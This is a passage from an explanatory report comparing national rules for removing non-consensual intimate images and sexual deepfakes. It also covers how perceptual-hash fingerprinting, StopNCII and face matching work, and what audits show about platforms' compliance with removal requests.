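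Australia's 24-hour deadline is half as long as the British and American ones, but it starts only when the platform receives the Commissioner's notice. The Act doesn't limit how long the Commissioner may take to investigate, so the total wait depends on the office's workload. Because officials have already examined the case, the platform has much less reason to delete lawful pictures out of caution. If the platform thinks the officials got it wrong, a tribunal can review the notice.

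A regulator can also spend months pursuing one stubborn offender, which few victims could do. One man posted fake nudes of prominent Australian women on a foreign website and told the Commissioner that a removal notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. In September 2025, the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. By then he had travelled to Australia, and the case probably would not have got far if he had stayed away.

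Regulators and courts disagree about whether a national order can require deletion everywhere. In May 2024, an Australian judge refused to extend an order that would have made X hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users worldwide. X had already blocked the video for Australians, and the judge did not think the "reasonable steps" in the Commissioner's notice, issued under another part of the same Act, included global removal. In September 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X to pay C$100,000 for hiding an intimate image from users in Canada instead of removing it altogether. Worldwide removal suits intimate images better, because people who want to humiliate a woman can get around a geographic block by disguising their location, and her relatives and employers may live abroad.

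British Columbia's law lets a victim obtain a removal order without going to an ordinary court. Quebec relies on court orders, with fines or imprisonment for anyone who ignores one, according to *X Marks the Spot*, an opinion post from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC. The federal Online Harms Act, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, would have given platforms 24 hours to remove an intimate image after a user flagged it, unless the flag was "trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith". CIPPIC points out that platforms would also have had to keep a record of the material to preserve evidence for a prosecution or an appeal. The American removal rule has no such requirement.

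All of these systems assume that the victim knows where the image is. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, one survivor describes women who realise only in hindsight that someone may have drugged and filmed them, and who then start "trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves.

South Korea has gone furthest in relieving victims of that work. Its Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, which opened in 2018 with state funding, searches for copies, sends deletion requests to sites at home and abroad, and keeps checking whether the images have reappeared. The centre reported helping more than 10,000 people in 2024 and handling about 300,000 deletions. Synthetic or edited images affected 1,384 of those people, more than three times as many as in 2023.

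Korean hosts must act "without delay" once a victim or a recognised support body asks, but the statute sets no deadline in hours. A host that can't tell whether an image is illegal may block it temporarily and ask the state's content regulator, the Korea Media Communications Standards Commission, for a ruling. Larger services must also compare uploaded videos with a state database of known illegal footage. If a foreign site ignores a request, the commission can have Korean internet providers block the page. This blocking power is effective but needs scrutiny, because the commission also reviews many other kinds of online content and its predecessor often faced accusations of political bias.

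### Two hours in India, no set time in the EU

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. A platform that receives a complaint from a person shown nude or in a sexual act, or from someone acting on their behalf, now has two hours, down from 24, to take reasonable measures to remove the content. The deadline for obeying a court order or a government notice fell from 36 hours to three. A platform that fails to comply can lose its immunity for what its users post, much as a host can under American copyright law.

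The largest platforms have moderators working around the clock and can plausibly meet a two-hour deadline. On a small forum, a volunteer who checks messages once a day can meet a 48-hour deadline, but a two-hour deadline requires someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Such a forum will probably let software delete whatever anyone reports.

That would do limited damage if the rule covered only nudity, but the same two-hour deadline applies to complaints about impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" of the person complaining. A politician could use the rule against an edited photograph that mocks him, and a moderator would have very little time to decide whether it was satire. Anyone unhappy with a platform's decision can appeal to a government-appointed committee, though satire about current events may no longer be relevant by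 the time an appeal succeeds.

When a platform receives a court order or government notice, it does not have to decide whether the content is illegal. Meeting a three-hour deadline is still demanding for its staff, but it takes less judgment. However, an official may be wrong, and three hours leaves the platform almost no time to object.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024, sets no fixed deadline for removal. Anyone can send a notice, not only the person shown. The host must decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and if the notice makes the illegality obvious, the host risks losing its immunity unless it acts "expeditiously". A moderator can therefore remove a blatant fake in ten minutes and spend three days on a disputed case, but a victim still waiting on the third day can't point to a deadline the host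 has missed.

The EU requires platforms to handle notices from trusted flaggers first, rather than setting a removal deadline. National regulators give this status to organisations with proven expertise. A victim who reports through a specialist charity with this status gets a quick answer to a request that an expert has already checked. This seems a better compromise than relying on a victim's notice alone or a regulator's investigation, provided the charity has enough staff. UK ministers also have the power to designate trusted flaggers for intimate images.

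The EU also gives uploaders the strongest protections. A host must tell uploaders why it removed their content, and all but small companies must let them complain internally and then take the dispute to an outside body. Fines for breaking the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

EU law has two weaknesses for victims. First, the Digital Services Act relies on other EU law and each country's own law to determine whether a fake nude is illegal. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalize sharing such fakes when doing so is likely to cause serious harm, but gives them until June 2027. Second, EU law forbids general monitoring duties, so hosts are not broadly required to keep removed images from being reposted. However, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2019 that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one already found illegal.

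Data protection law may fill some of this gap. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a Romanian advertising site. Someone had posted a false advertisement there offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs. The site removed it within an hour of her request, faster than any deadline discussed here, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the site was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. If courts apply the same reasoning to social networks, European hosts may have to check some content in advance, which the notice rules alone do not require.

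### The rules side by side

| | Who triggers removal | Deadline and start | Copies and stay-down | Uploader's appeal | Main penalty | Foreign sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Person shown or her representative | 48 hours from the report | Same or substantially the same content the service identifies; fingerprint matching under a separate measure | Complaint to the service | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is more; prosecution for defying an Ofcom decision | Covered if they have significant UK links; courts can order blocking |
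| Australia | Regulator, after a complaint or objection | 24 hours from the notice, unless extended | Only the images in the notice | Tribunal review | A$825,000 for a company, at the rate set in 2024 | Covered, but hard to penalise |
| India | Person shown or her representative; separately, a court or the government | 2 hours from the complaint; 3 hours from an order | Official guidance asks large platforms to block re-uploads | Government-appointed committee | Loss of immunity | Covered, but the threat works mainly on companies with business in India |
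| South Korea | Victim, support body or regulator | "Without delay" after the request | Larger services screen uploaded videos | Objection to the regulator | 3% of revenue | Regulator can have pages blocked |
| EU | Anyone; trusted flaggers have priority | No fixed hours | No general monitoring; courts can order removal of identical posts | Reasons, internal complaint and outside dispute body | 6% of worldwide turnover | Covered if they offer services in the EU; must appoint a representative |
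| British Columbia | Tribunal, on the victim's application | Set by the order | Only the images in the order | Court review | C$5,000 a day for a platform | Tribunal has demanded worldwide removal |

### One fake image on a foreign forum

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a forum on a Friday evening. People all over the world use the forum, but its operator and servers are in a country with no removal law.

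If she lives in the UK, she can report the image to the forum at once, and the forum should remove it by Sunday evening. If it ignores her, she can complain to Ofcom, but Ofcom uses complaints to decide which services to investigate and does not rule on individual images. Penalties take a long time and may not change much. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) lists fines of £540,000 for the message board 4chan and £950,000 for the provider of a suicide forum, both for breaches of other duties. Ofcom was still concerned that the suicide forum did not consistently restrict access from Britain, and 4chan had earlier sued Ofcom in an American court. Her most useful step is probably to report the page to search engines as well. The big ones do business in the UK and have strong reasons to comply within 48 hours, and once they do, strangers who search for her name will be much less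 likely to find the picture.

An Australian victim would complain to the eSafety Commissioner, whose staff would review the case before sending the forum a notice. The forum then has 24 hours from the notice to remove the image. An operator who ignores Australian law may ignore the notice, but the Commissioner can also send one to the forum's hosting company. That company can take the image offline without the operator's help, and it may have other customers and a reputation to protect. It would probably take an official notice more seriously than an email from a stranger.

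In South Korea, she would contact the support centre, which would ask the forum to remove the image and would search other sites for copies she hasn't seen. If the forum refused, the regulator could have Korean internet providers block the page. The image would still be available to people abroad and to anyone in South Korea using a VPN.

None of the three can reliably make the forum delete the file, so each relies on another company with more to lose, such as a search engine, a server company or an internet provider. Most hosts are easier to deal with than this forum, even without a legal deadline. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, a charity service that can ask sites to remove images but can't compel them, told MPs that its takedown rate was over 90%. In a letter to Ofcom, *Non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), the Women and Equalities Committee cites that figure and asks what the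 regulator could do about websites that don't comply. Fixed deadlines mostly speed up removal by hosts that would have cooperated anyway. For the rest, a country's power to block a page or cut off its suppliers matters more than whether the deadline is two hours or 48.

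## How image fingerprints are made and shared between platforms

American law requires a host to remove "identical" copies of a reported image, and British law adds those that are "substantially the same", so a host needs a way to recognise a picture it has already seen. Moderators cannot compare every upload by eye with every image they have removed, and victims would not want companies to pass their photographs around for that purpose. Hosts instead compare fingerprints, short codes that software computes from an image. Unlike a watermark, which someone has to embed in a picture before releasing it, a fingerprint can be computed for any existing picture, including one whose maker would never have agreed to mark it.

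### Exact and approximate fingerprints

Software computes a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, from the exact bytes of a file. Identical files always produce the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces one that looks unrelated. In SHA-256, about half of the 256 bits change. Cryptographic hashes are therefore quick to look up and almost never match the wrong picture. But files often change unintentionally. Social networks recompress uploads, and a phone may save a picture in another format, so copying a fake from one site to another usually creates a new file with a different hash.

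A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar hashes. *Similarity at scale*, an explainer from the technology co-operative Hypha, reproduces a scale that runs from cryptographic hashes, through perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA and PDQ, to matching by machine-learned models. Methods further along the scale can match more heavily altered images but need more computing power.

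### From a photograph to 256 bits

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its photo-matching algorithm PDQ in August 2019 for anyone to use. PDQ reduces a photograph to 256 bits in three steps:

1. The software discards colour, smooths the picture and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. Fine detail disappears.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, a calculation also used in JPEG compression, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns. Some patterns are broad changes from light to dark across the whole picture, and others are rapid ripples. PDQ keeps 256 numbers, which give the strength of the broader patterns.
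3. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

In matrix terms, if A is the 64 × 64 grid and D is a 16 × 64 matrix holding the wave patterns, the 256 numbers are the entries of D A Dᵀ. Brightening the whole picture evenly changes only its average, which PDQ leaves out, and raising the contrast multiplies all 256 numbers by the same factor. Neither changes which numbers lie above the median, so the bits hardly change. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100. Its documentation recommends discarding hashes that score below 50, because an almost uniform picture, such as a dark frame, has too few features to identify it.

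To compare two pictures, a host counts the positions at which their hashes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. The documentation recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. Suppose a host has the hash of a fake nude and receives two uploads, one a recompressed copy of the fake and the other an unrelated photograph. The first 16 bits of each hash, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

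| Picture | First 16 bits | Bits that differ from the fake |
|---|---|---|
| The fake | 1011 0010 1101 0100 | |
| Recompressed copy | 1011 0010 1011 0100 | 2 |
| Unrelated photograph | 0110 1011 1000 0101 | 8 |

Over all 256 bits, the recompressed copy might still differ in only two, well within the limit of 31. The unrelated photograph would differ in about 128, because unrelated bits agree half the time, so the host would let it through.

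If the fingerprint bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, the distance between two fingerprints would average 128, with a standard deviation of 8, and a distance of 31 or less would occur about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Unrelated photographs fall within that distance much more often because many share a basic layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain wall.

A newly generated image of the same woman usually matches no better than the unrelated photograph. If the generator gives her a different pose and setting, the arrangement of light and dark changes, and the distance will usually be near 128. PDQ does not identify who is in a picture. Her face covers a small part of the 64 × 64 grid and has little effect on the broad patterns that determine the bits. Even a complete list of the fakes a host has removed will therefore usually fail to match a newly generated one.

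### Edited copies

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested how well PDQ matches edited pictures, using 225,887 images that Australian police had seized and classified as child exploitation material. They altered each image in set ways and counted it as a match if its hash changed by no more than 30 bits. Changing the file format left the hash unchanged in about 95% of cases, and 99.96% of the converted images matched. Most images with a caption added also matched, but slightly more than half of those with an opaque logo in the corner did not. Cropping had an even greater effect, and trimming less than 5% of a picture could put it over the limit.

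*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) ran similar tests on a larger set of methods, searching a list of almost 99,000 product photographs with copies altered in 35 ways. Each method's threshold was set so that about one in ten million unrelated pairs would match. PDQ identified 49.5% of the altered copies. It handled compression, resizing and colour changes almost perfectly but found none of the copies cropped to the central 70% of each side. Neural networks trained specifically to detect copies did better, and the best identified 75.5%. When the picture appeared inside a screenshot, the best method found 18% of copies and the perceptual hashes found none. People share pictures by screenshot every day, so many missed copies will come from people who are not trying to avoid detection.

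For synthetic intimate images, the most important kind of edit changes the body but roughly keeps the pose, face and background of the source photograph. The closest test in this benchmark used products. Kazempourradi and colleagues had 54 photographs that were recoloured or re-mounted versions of pictures already on the list, such as the same design on another item. In 216 searches, PDQ matched the version to the listed picture 31 times, or 14%. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, did so 96 times, and a network trained for copy detection did so 139 times. In the logo test, a logo covering at most a sixteenth of the picture was also enough to break more than half the matches. A fabricated body usually covers more than that, although it may change the pattern of light and dark less than a solid logo does. PDQ would probably catch only a minority of such edits.

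Matching similar images can help or harm the woman pictured. Two fakes based on the same holiday photograph may be similar enough for one fingerprint to match both. But a fake's fingerprint may also match the original photograph, and a host that automatically deletes every match would then remove an innocent picture from her own profile. A moderator who compared the two would see the difference at once.

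### Missed copies and false matches

A host can catch more altered copies by raising the limit above 31 bits, but more unrelated pictures then match as well. This improves recall, the share of true copies that a system finds, but lowers precision, the share of its matches that are correct. To catch cropped pictures, Dalins and colleagues considered comparing each upload with several rotated and flipped versions of the listed hashes. The closest version was still about 57 bits away on average, so the limit would have had to rise to nearly 60, which would have produced many more false matches.

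The length of the list affects the number of false matches as much as the limit does. If a list holds N fingerprints and an unrelated picture has a probability p of matching each one, an innocent upload will produce N × p false matches on average. With a list of two million fingerprints and a false-match rate of one in a billion, that is 0.002 per upload, so a service that receives ten million pictures a day would get 20,000 false matches a day. At one in ten million, the rate at which Kazempourradi and colleagues set their thresholds, it would get two million. They could not measure rates as low as one in a billion even with tens of thousands of test searches, so a large service has to learn its true error rate from its own matches.

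Different intimate images may also be mistaken for one another more often than images in a varied collection. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were 1 unusually often in the police images, while the pattern was more even across all their test collections combined. They attributed this to features that recur within a genre. A second automatic check may not remove these errors. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried confirming each match by comparing local details of the two pictures. At the same rate of false matches, this found no more true copies, largely because the remaining false matches were near-copies whose details also matched.

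Video needs its own fingerprinting method because people can change a video's length as well as its appearance. One of Meta's systems, TMK+PDQF, samples 15 frames per second, computes numbers like those behind PDQ for each frame, and averages them over various periods to produce a single fingerprint of about 256 kilobytes. Dalins and colleagues tested it on 3,366 police videos and found that it reliably recognised videos with a new format, bitrate or size, but did much worse when an editor had added footage or covered part of the picture. Meta's simpler alternative, vPDQ, hashes individual frames and counts two videos as a match when they share enough similar ones. It suits short clips from longer videos, because their frames still resemble those in the original. A host that has only cryptographic hashes for video will miss a video once someone re-encodes it.

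### StopNCII, step by step

A host can match only the fingerprints it has, and a victim may not know where an image will appear next. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL has run since December 2021, lets an adult share an image's fingerprint with many companies at once, even before anyone has posted the image.

Suppose a woman has found a fake nude of herself on a social network and saved a copy. She opens the StopNCII website, confirms that she is the person shown and that the picture includes nudity or a sexual act, and selects the file. Her phone or computer then computes the hash. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, and the picture stays with her, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* (2024). Participating companies download the list of hashes and compare them with pictures on their services.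 By late 2024 these companies included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snap and Microsoft's search engine Bing.

StopNCII's staff don't see the picture, so they can't confirm that it is intimate. When a service finds a match, it checks the picture against its own policy and decides what to do. A service that bans nudity can delete the picture without asking about consent. An adult site has a harder decision, because a performer may be selling the picture there herself, and someone else may have submitted its hash out of malice. Services can report confirmed images and false matches back to StopNCII, which helps the other members.

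Hashing on the device protects the victim's privacy well, but a leaked list of hashes could still expose what the images show. Researchers cited by Kazempourradi and colleagues have reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes.

StopNCII works less well for fabricated images than for real ones because a victim needs the file to hash it. Someone who shared a private photograph usually still has it, but the victim of a fake may have only heard about it from a friend. A host that receives her complaint has the file and could add the hash itself, and SWGfL has been testing this kind of sharing between companies. StopNCII also cannot help with sites that do not take part or with encrypted conversations that a service cannot read.

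On 26 November 2025, SWGfL announced that StopNCII was protecting two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and had supported over 785,000 cases (UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025)). That is about two and a half images per case. These figures measure how many fingerprints people have submitted. They don't measure how many of the images anyone tried to post, how many uploads matched or how many images platforms removed. One person can open several cases, so the number of people helped may be lower, and the totals don't separate real photographs from fakes.

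By the end of August 2025, the list held about 1.85 million hashes and member companies had confirmed 37,772 matches, roughly one for every 49 hashes. A hash with no match is not necessarily useless, because many people submit an image after a former partner threatens to post it, and if he never does, there is no match to count. One hash can also match many uploads. Microsoft reported that Bing alone had acted on 268,899 images by August 2024, seven times the later total for all members, so the two figures must count different things. Neither measures the proportion of attempted uploads that got through.

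### Images of children and the older PhotoDNA system

StopNCII accepts only images of people who were adults at the time. For pictures of people under 18, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation, runs a free service called Take It Down. The service opened in early 2023, before the Act of the same name, and is separate from it. Like StopNCII, it computes the hash on the user's device and passes only the hash to participating companies. Eligibility depends on the person's age in the picture, so a woman of 25 would use Take It Down for a photograph taken when she was 16.

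A match has different consequences when the person shown is a child. Consent is irrelevant, and American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they find it. NCMEC also keeps separate lists of images that its analysts have viewed and classified, so a company can block a match on one of those lists with little hesitation. No organisation keeps such lists on a comparable scale for adults. NCMEC's analysts have not viewed the images behind hashes submitted through Take It Down, so those hashes are more like the ones from StopNCII.

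Companies were using PhotoDNA to find known images of child abuse long before PDQ existed. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. It divides a small greyscale version of a picture into a grid and records how sharply brightness changes within each part, producing a fingerprint of 144 numbers. It is free, but users must sign a licence. Dalins and colleagues praised its record in child protection but regretted that the licence largely confines it to organisations dealing with child exploitation material. Kazempourradi and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because of this restriction.

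A shared fingerprint list for adults needs an algorithm that every member can run, because PhotoDNA and PDQ fingerprints cannot be compared with each other. PDQ's code is open, so any member can run it and outsiders can measure its errors. Abusers can also study the code, and researchers have shown that someone who knows how a perceptual hash works can disguise a picture to avoid a match or make an innocent picture match.

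### Ofcom's matching measure and the planned UK list

Companies join StopNCII voluntarily, but in the UK many services now need fingerprint matching, or something just as good, to comply with the law. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, set out the regulator's decision to add matching to its codes of practice, with the aim that services use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure took effect on 30 September. Because the measure is part of a code, a service may use another method, but Ofcom said that the service must then prove that its systems are equally effective at curbing the spread of these images.

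Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) apply the hash-matching measure to services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are pornographic or file-sharing services of any size, or if they have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. The largest services are covered even at medium risk. According to Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results*, a parallel measure applies to large general search engines.

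A service must check the pictures already on its site within a reasonable time, and new ones before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. It must use perceptual hashes for photographs. For video, it may use cryptographic hashes if its hash list supports nothing else, so some services will still miss re-encoded videos. The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, not private chats. It also applies only where matching is "technically feasible", so companies that want to avoid the expense will have an incentive to claim that it isn't.

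Ofcom's rules on errors distinguish between verified and unverified hashes. A hash is verified if someone judged the image to be intimate image abuse when adding it to the list. The first time a picture matches an unverified hash, the service must review the picture instead of assuming that it is illegal. It may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more human review where a service has tuned its matching to catch more copies or relies on unverified hashes. The service must reconsider its settings at least every six months and record its reasons for them.

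A service that decides a hash is wrong should remove it from the list, but a mistaken match does not necessarily mean the hash is wrong. If the hash of a fake nude matches the clothed photograph it was made from, the moderator should leave the photograph up and keep the hash on the list, unless the two images have exactly the same hash. Services must also take reasonable steps to add the hash of any intimate image they find that is not already on their list. This comes close to a stay-down duty, and it helps victims who never had a copy of the fake. The American removal rule has no equivalent requirement.

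By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services that it did not name. Several of the 25 were installing StopNCII's system. Several services had blocked visitors from the UK instead, which leaves the images available everywhere else.

Ministers also plan to designate an official registry, as the Crime and Policing Act requires. Quinn reported in *Tech Firms Ordered to Delete “Revenge Porn” Within 48 Hours* that the government also planned guidance for internet providers on blocking sites outside the law's reach. If trained staff checked each image once, the registry could spare small services from judging unverified matches themselves. But a mistake in the registry would spread to every company that used it, so uploaders would need a way to get both the registry and each company's decision corrected.

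An Ofcom official told ITV News, in a report that STV News published, that a victim would "need to report it once", and ministers have said the same. That will be true only if the victim or a host has the file, the services use the same list, and the copies stay close enough to the original to match. A new fake of the same person would need a new report under the registry too.

### Matching a face instead of a file

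To recognise a new fake, a host would have to match the person shown in it. Face-recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a template, that stays similar across photographs of the same person and differs between people. A woman could enrol by supplying a few photographs of herself, and a host could compare her template with the faces in new uploads. Pose, clothing and background would matter much less, so one enrolment could catch many generated images of her, even if each had a different composition.

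YouTube began offering a tool of this kind to creators in October 2025. A creator proves her identity with a document and a short video of her face, and YouTube then shows her videos that may contain an AI-generated version of her. The tool covers all kinds of fakes, and she has to request any removal herself.

A face match shows who seems to be in a picture, but for intimate images the host must also decide at least whether the picture is sexual and whether the person consented. The first decision needs software that detects nudity, but neither that software nor the face match shows consent. If an adult performer or a woman who publishes nude photographs of herself enrolled to stop fakes, the system would also flag her own lawful images. The host would have to let her approve particular accounts or ask her about each match.

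Here too, a longer list produces more false matches. Suppose 100,000 people enrol, a site receives 500,000 sexual images a day, and the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of faces. Each image then produces 0.1 false matches on average, or 50,000 a day in total. Cutting the error rate to one in 100 million would reduce that to 500 a day, but the stricter setting would also miss more genuine matches, particularly where the face is small or turned away. Relatives and lookalikes would account for some errors, and face-recognition systems have often made more errors for some ethnic groups than for others. A performer could lose income because she resembles someone on the list.

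Face matching poses greater privacy risks than file matching. To find one enrolled woman, the host has to compute a template for every face it checks, including those of people who never agreed to it. European data protection law specially restricts biometric data used to identify people. The enrolment list would in effect name people who fear that someone will publish sexual images of them, and unlike a password, a face cannot be replaced after a leak. An abuser could also enrol with his victim's photographs and use the alerts to find pictures of her, so the service would need strict identity checks, which some victims would find intimidating.

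These objections apply most strongly to a permanent search across all platforms. A narrower design would start with a valid removal request. The host would take a template from the reported image, compare it only with sexual images on its own service, send possible matches to a moderator, and delete the template after a few months. The list would contain tens or hundreds of faces instead of 100,000. In the example above, 100 enrolled faces at the original error rate would produce 50 false matches a day, few enough for people to check. The victim would not have to supply any more photographs, and she could refuse the search. The search would still miss images that hide her face, and a fake on another host would require a separate request.

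## What audits and removal records show about compliance

Very few people outside the platforms know how often hosts remove a reported intimate image on time. The best experiment dates from 2024, before the US removal duty existed, and nobody appears to have published a similar test since the FTC began enforcing that duty in May 2026. The other evidence comes from copyright notices, reviews of reporting forms, and figures that platforms and public bodies publish about their own work.

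### Fifty fake nudes on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether X handled a report differently when the report cited a law. They generated five nude pictures of women who do not exist, and used facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

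The researchers waited at least ten days, in case X acted on its own, and then posed as the women shown. They reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringement. The messages were nearly identical, except that the nudity reports claimed the picture showed the sender, while the copyright reports claimed the sender owned the copyright and included the legal statements required in a copyright notice.

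X removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringement, taking about 13 to 25 hours, with an average of 20.3. Over the next three weeks, it removed none of the 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity and did not reply to those reports. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that had received copyright complaints and took no action against the other five, although its policy called for permanently suspending people who post non-consensual nudity.

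X could remove an image in about a day, but at the time only the copyright reports carried a realistic risk of a lawsuit. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan news article, quotes Li's conclusion that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." If Li is right, the FTC's power to impose penalties should make X handle nudity reports faster too.

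The experiment doesn't fully isolate the law's effect, because the two forms also asked for different things. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a signed legal statement. The nudity form asked for official identification, which doesn't exist for an invented woman. X might have rejected some reports for that reason, though it never asked for anything more.

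The copyright claims were also weak, because American law generally does not recognise copyright in a picture made entirely by AI. X still accepted all 25 claims. It seems to have acted on properly worded notices without looking closely at whether they were true, which supports critics' fear that requiring fast removal will lead platforms to take down lawful images too.

The 50 posts provide fewer than 50 independent tests. X removed all the copies of the same woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only five decisions about the copyright reports. If the 25 nudity reports were independent, zero removals would imply, with 95% confidence, that X's true removal rate for such reports was below about 11%. If they amounted to five decisions, the limit would be about 45%. Even with only five decisions per form, the difference between the two forms would be unlikely to be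 due to chance. If the form made no difference, a split of five removals on one form and none on the other, whichever form had the removals, would happen about once in 126 times.

All five pictures showed young white women, so the experiment can't show whether X treats other victims differently. The posts came from accounts with few followers and received about eight views each, and X might respond faster to an image that thousands of people are sharing or that journalists are asking about. The experiment also covered only X in 2024, and the company has since added an option for reports under the Take It Down Act.

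In a preliminary test on X, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of a picture left a second copy online, even if the same account had posted both. Repeating this test now would directly check compliance with the Act's rule on identical copies.

Repeating the whole experiment would be harder. The Act protects identifiable people, so a request about an invented woman is not valid and a platform could lawfully ignore it. A volunteer who posted a nude picture of herself could not truthfully say that someone had published it without her consent. Helplines that send requests for real victims could test compliance more easily, by recording when they sent each request and when the image came down.

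### Copyright notices to search engines and hosts

A second study covers many more images and websites, but the researchers could not control who reported what. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses. The notices came from Lumen, an archive at Harvard University to which Google and some other companies forward the removal requests they receive. The team searched the archive for phrases such as "revenge porn", then used an AI model to discard irrelevant notices and to separate commercial notices, usually sent for performers whose paid material had leaked, from non-commercial ones about private images.

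For non-commercial requests, Google removed more than half of the addresses from its search results within 48 hours. Hosts were far slower to delete the pages themselves. Only 5.39% of addresses disappeared within 48 hours, and the median address took more than 45 days, during which anyone with the link could still open the image.

These times come from a smaller set of recent notices, whose web addresses the team checked every day. When Li and colleagues first released the study, they were tracking 1,564 notices, of which only 50 were non-commercial. The findings about private images may therefore rest on few victims, even though the archive is very large.

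The host figures also count time from the request to Google, because Lumen usually does not record when, or whether, the same person wrote to the host. Some hosts had probably ignored a request for weeks by then, while others may never have received one. A victim whose host deletes the picture promptly also has little reason to write to Google, so the sample overrepresents uncooperative hosts. This partly explains why hosts look so slow here even though the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline reports a takedown rate of over 90%. The helpline's figure also has no time limit, so an image removed after two months would count as a success.

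Some recorded removals may not have happened. The team counted a web address as removed if it returned an error or redirected the visitor, but a website that blocked the researchers' software could produce the same result.

The non-commercial notices most often concerned smaller websites, and a court may be unable to reach a small site with an anonymous owner. Some small sites do cooperate. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one forum that generally complied with requests and another that appeared to honour none.

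### Reporting forms at the May 2026 deadline

A victim has to find the reporting form before she can start the 48-hour clock. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reviewed the reporting routes of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store, where a logged-in user could report an app for pornography but could not specify an intimate fake.

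Indicator found that four of the other 15 platforms, including Bluesky and Twitch, had no way for people without an account to request removal. Roblox and another of the four told Indicator that they would add one on 19 May. Requiring an account is an obstacle for victims who left a platform to escape an abuser or never used it, and it conflicts with the FTC's guidance.

Even where platforms had a way to report these images, it was often hard to find or recognise. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content", which a victim might take to mean ordinary pornography. Indicator could not find a dedicated option in TikTok's app, although TikTok had an online form. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid services can push the official forms down in search results.

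For *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026, recording each screen a victim would see. All seven offered at least one route without an account, but some discouraged people from using it. Google, for example, invited users to sign in for faster help, and Snapchat warned that leaving out a username could limit its investigation. Snapchat also asked people to report the same image twice, once in the app and once through the web form.

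None of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline for a decision. X promised to notify people after "a few days", which could be longer than the Act allows for removal. The researchers finished as the deadline arrived, so platforms may have changed their messages since.

X and TikTok also hid a reported post from the person who reported it while they decided what to do, but left it visible to everyone else. This makes victims' testimony less reliable as evidence of removal, because a woman may reasonably think the platform has removed her picture when it has only hidden it from her. She would have to log out or ask a friend to check whether it was still up.

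A platform can have a reporting form and still not remove the images people report. X had a form for non-consensual nudity in 2024, but none of the reports the Michigan researchers sent through it led to a removal. A reviewer at the time would still have recorded X as having a reporting route. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who had reported intimate image abuse received no response from the platform, and 41% had reported content more than three times to get one. Those reports predate both the American and British removal duties, but every platform that ignored them had some way for victims to complain.

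### How the denominator changes a removal rate

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 reports of intimate images in a month. It rejects 250 as incomplete and finds that 50 repeat earlier reports, which leaves 700 valid requests. It removes 630 of those images, 560 of them within 48 hours. The service also contains 2,000 other intimate images that nobody has reported. From the same month, the platform could calculate any of these rates:

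| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests that ended in removal, however late | 630 ÷ 700 | 90% |
| Removals that met the deadline | 560 ÷ 630 | 89% |
| Valid requests that ended in removal within 48 hours | 560 ÷ 700 | 80% |
| All reports that ended in removal within 48 hours | 560 ÷ 1,000 | 56% |
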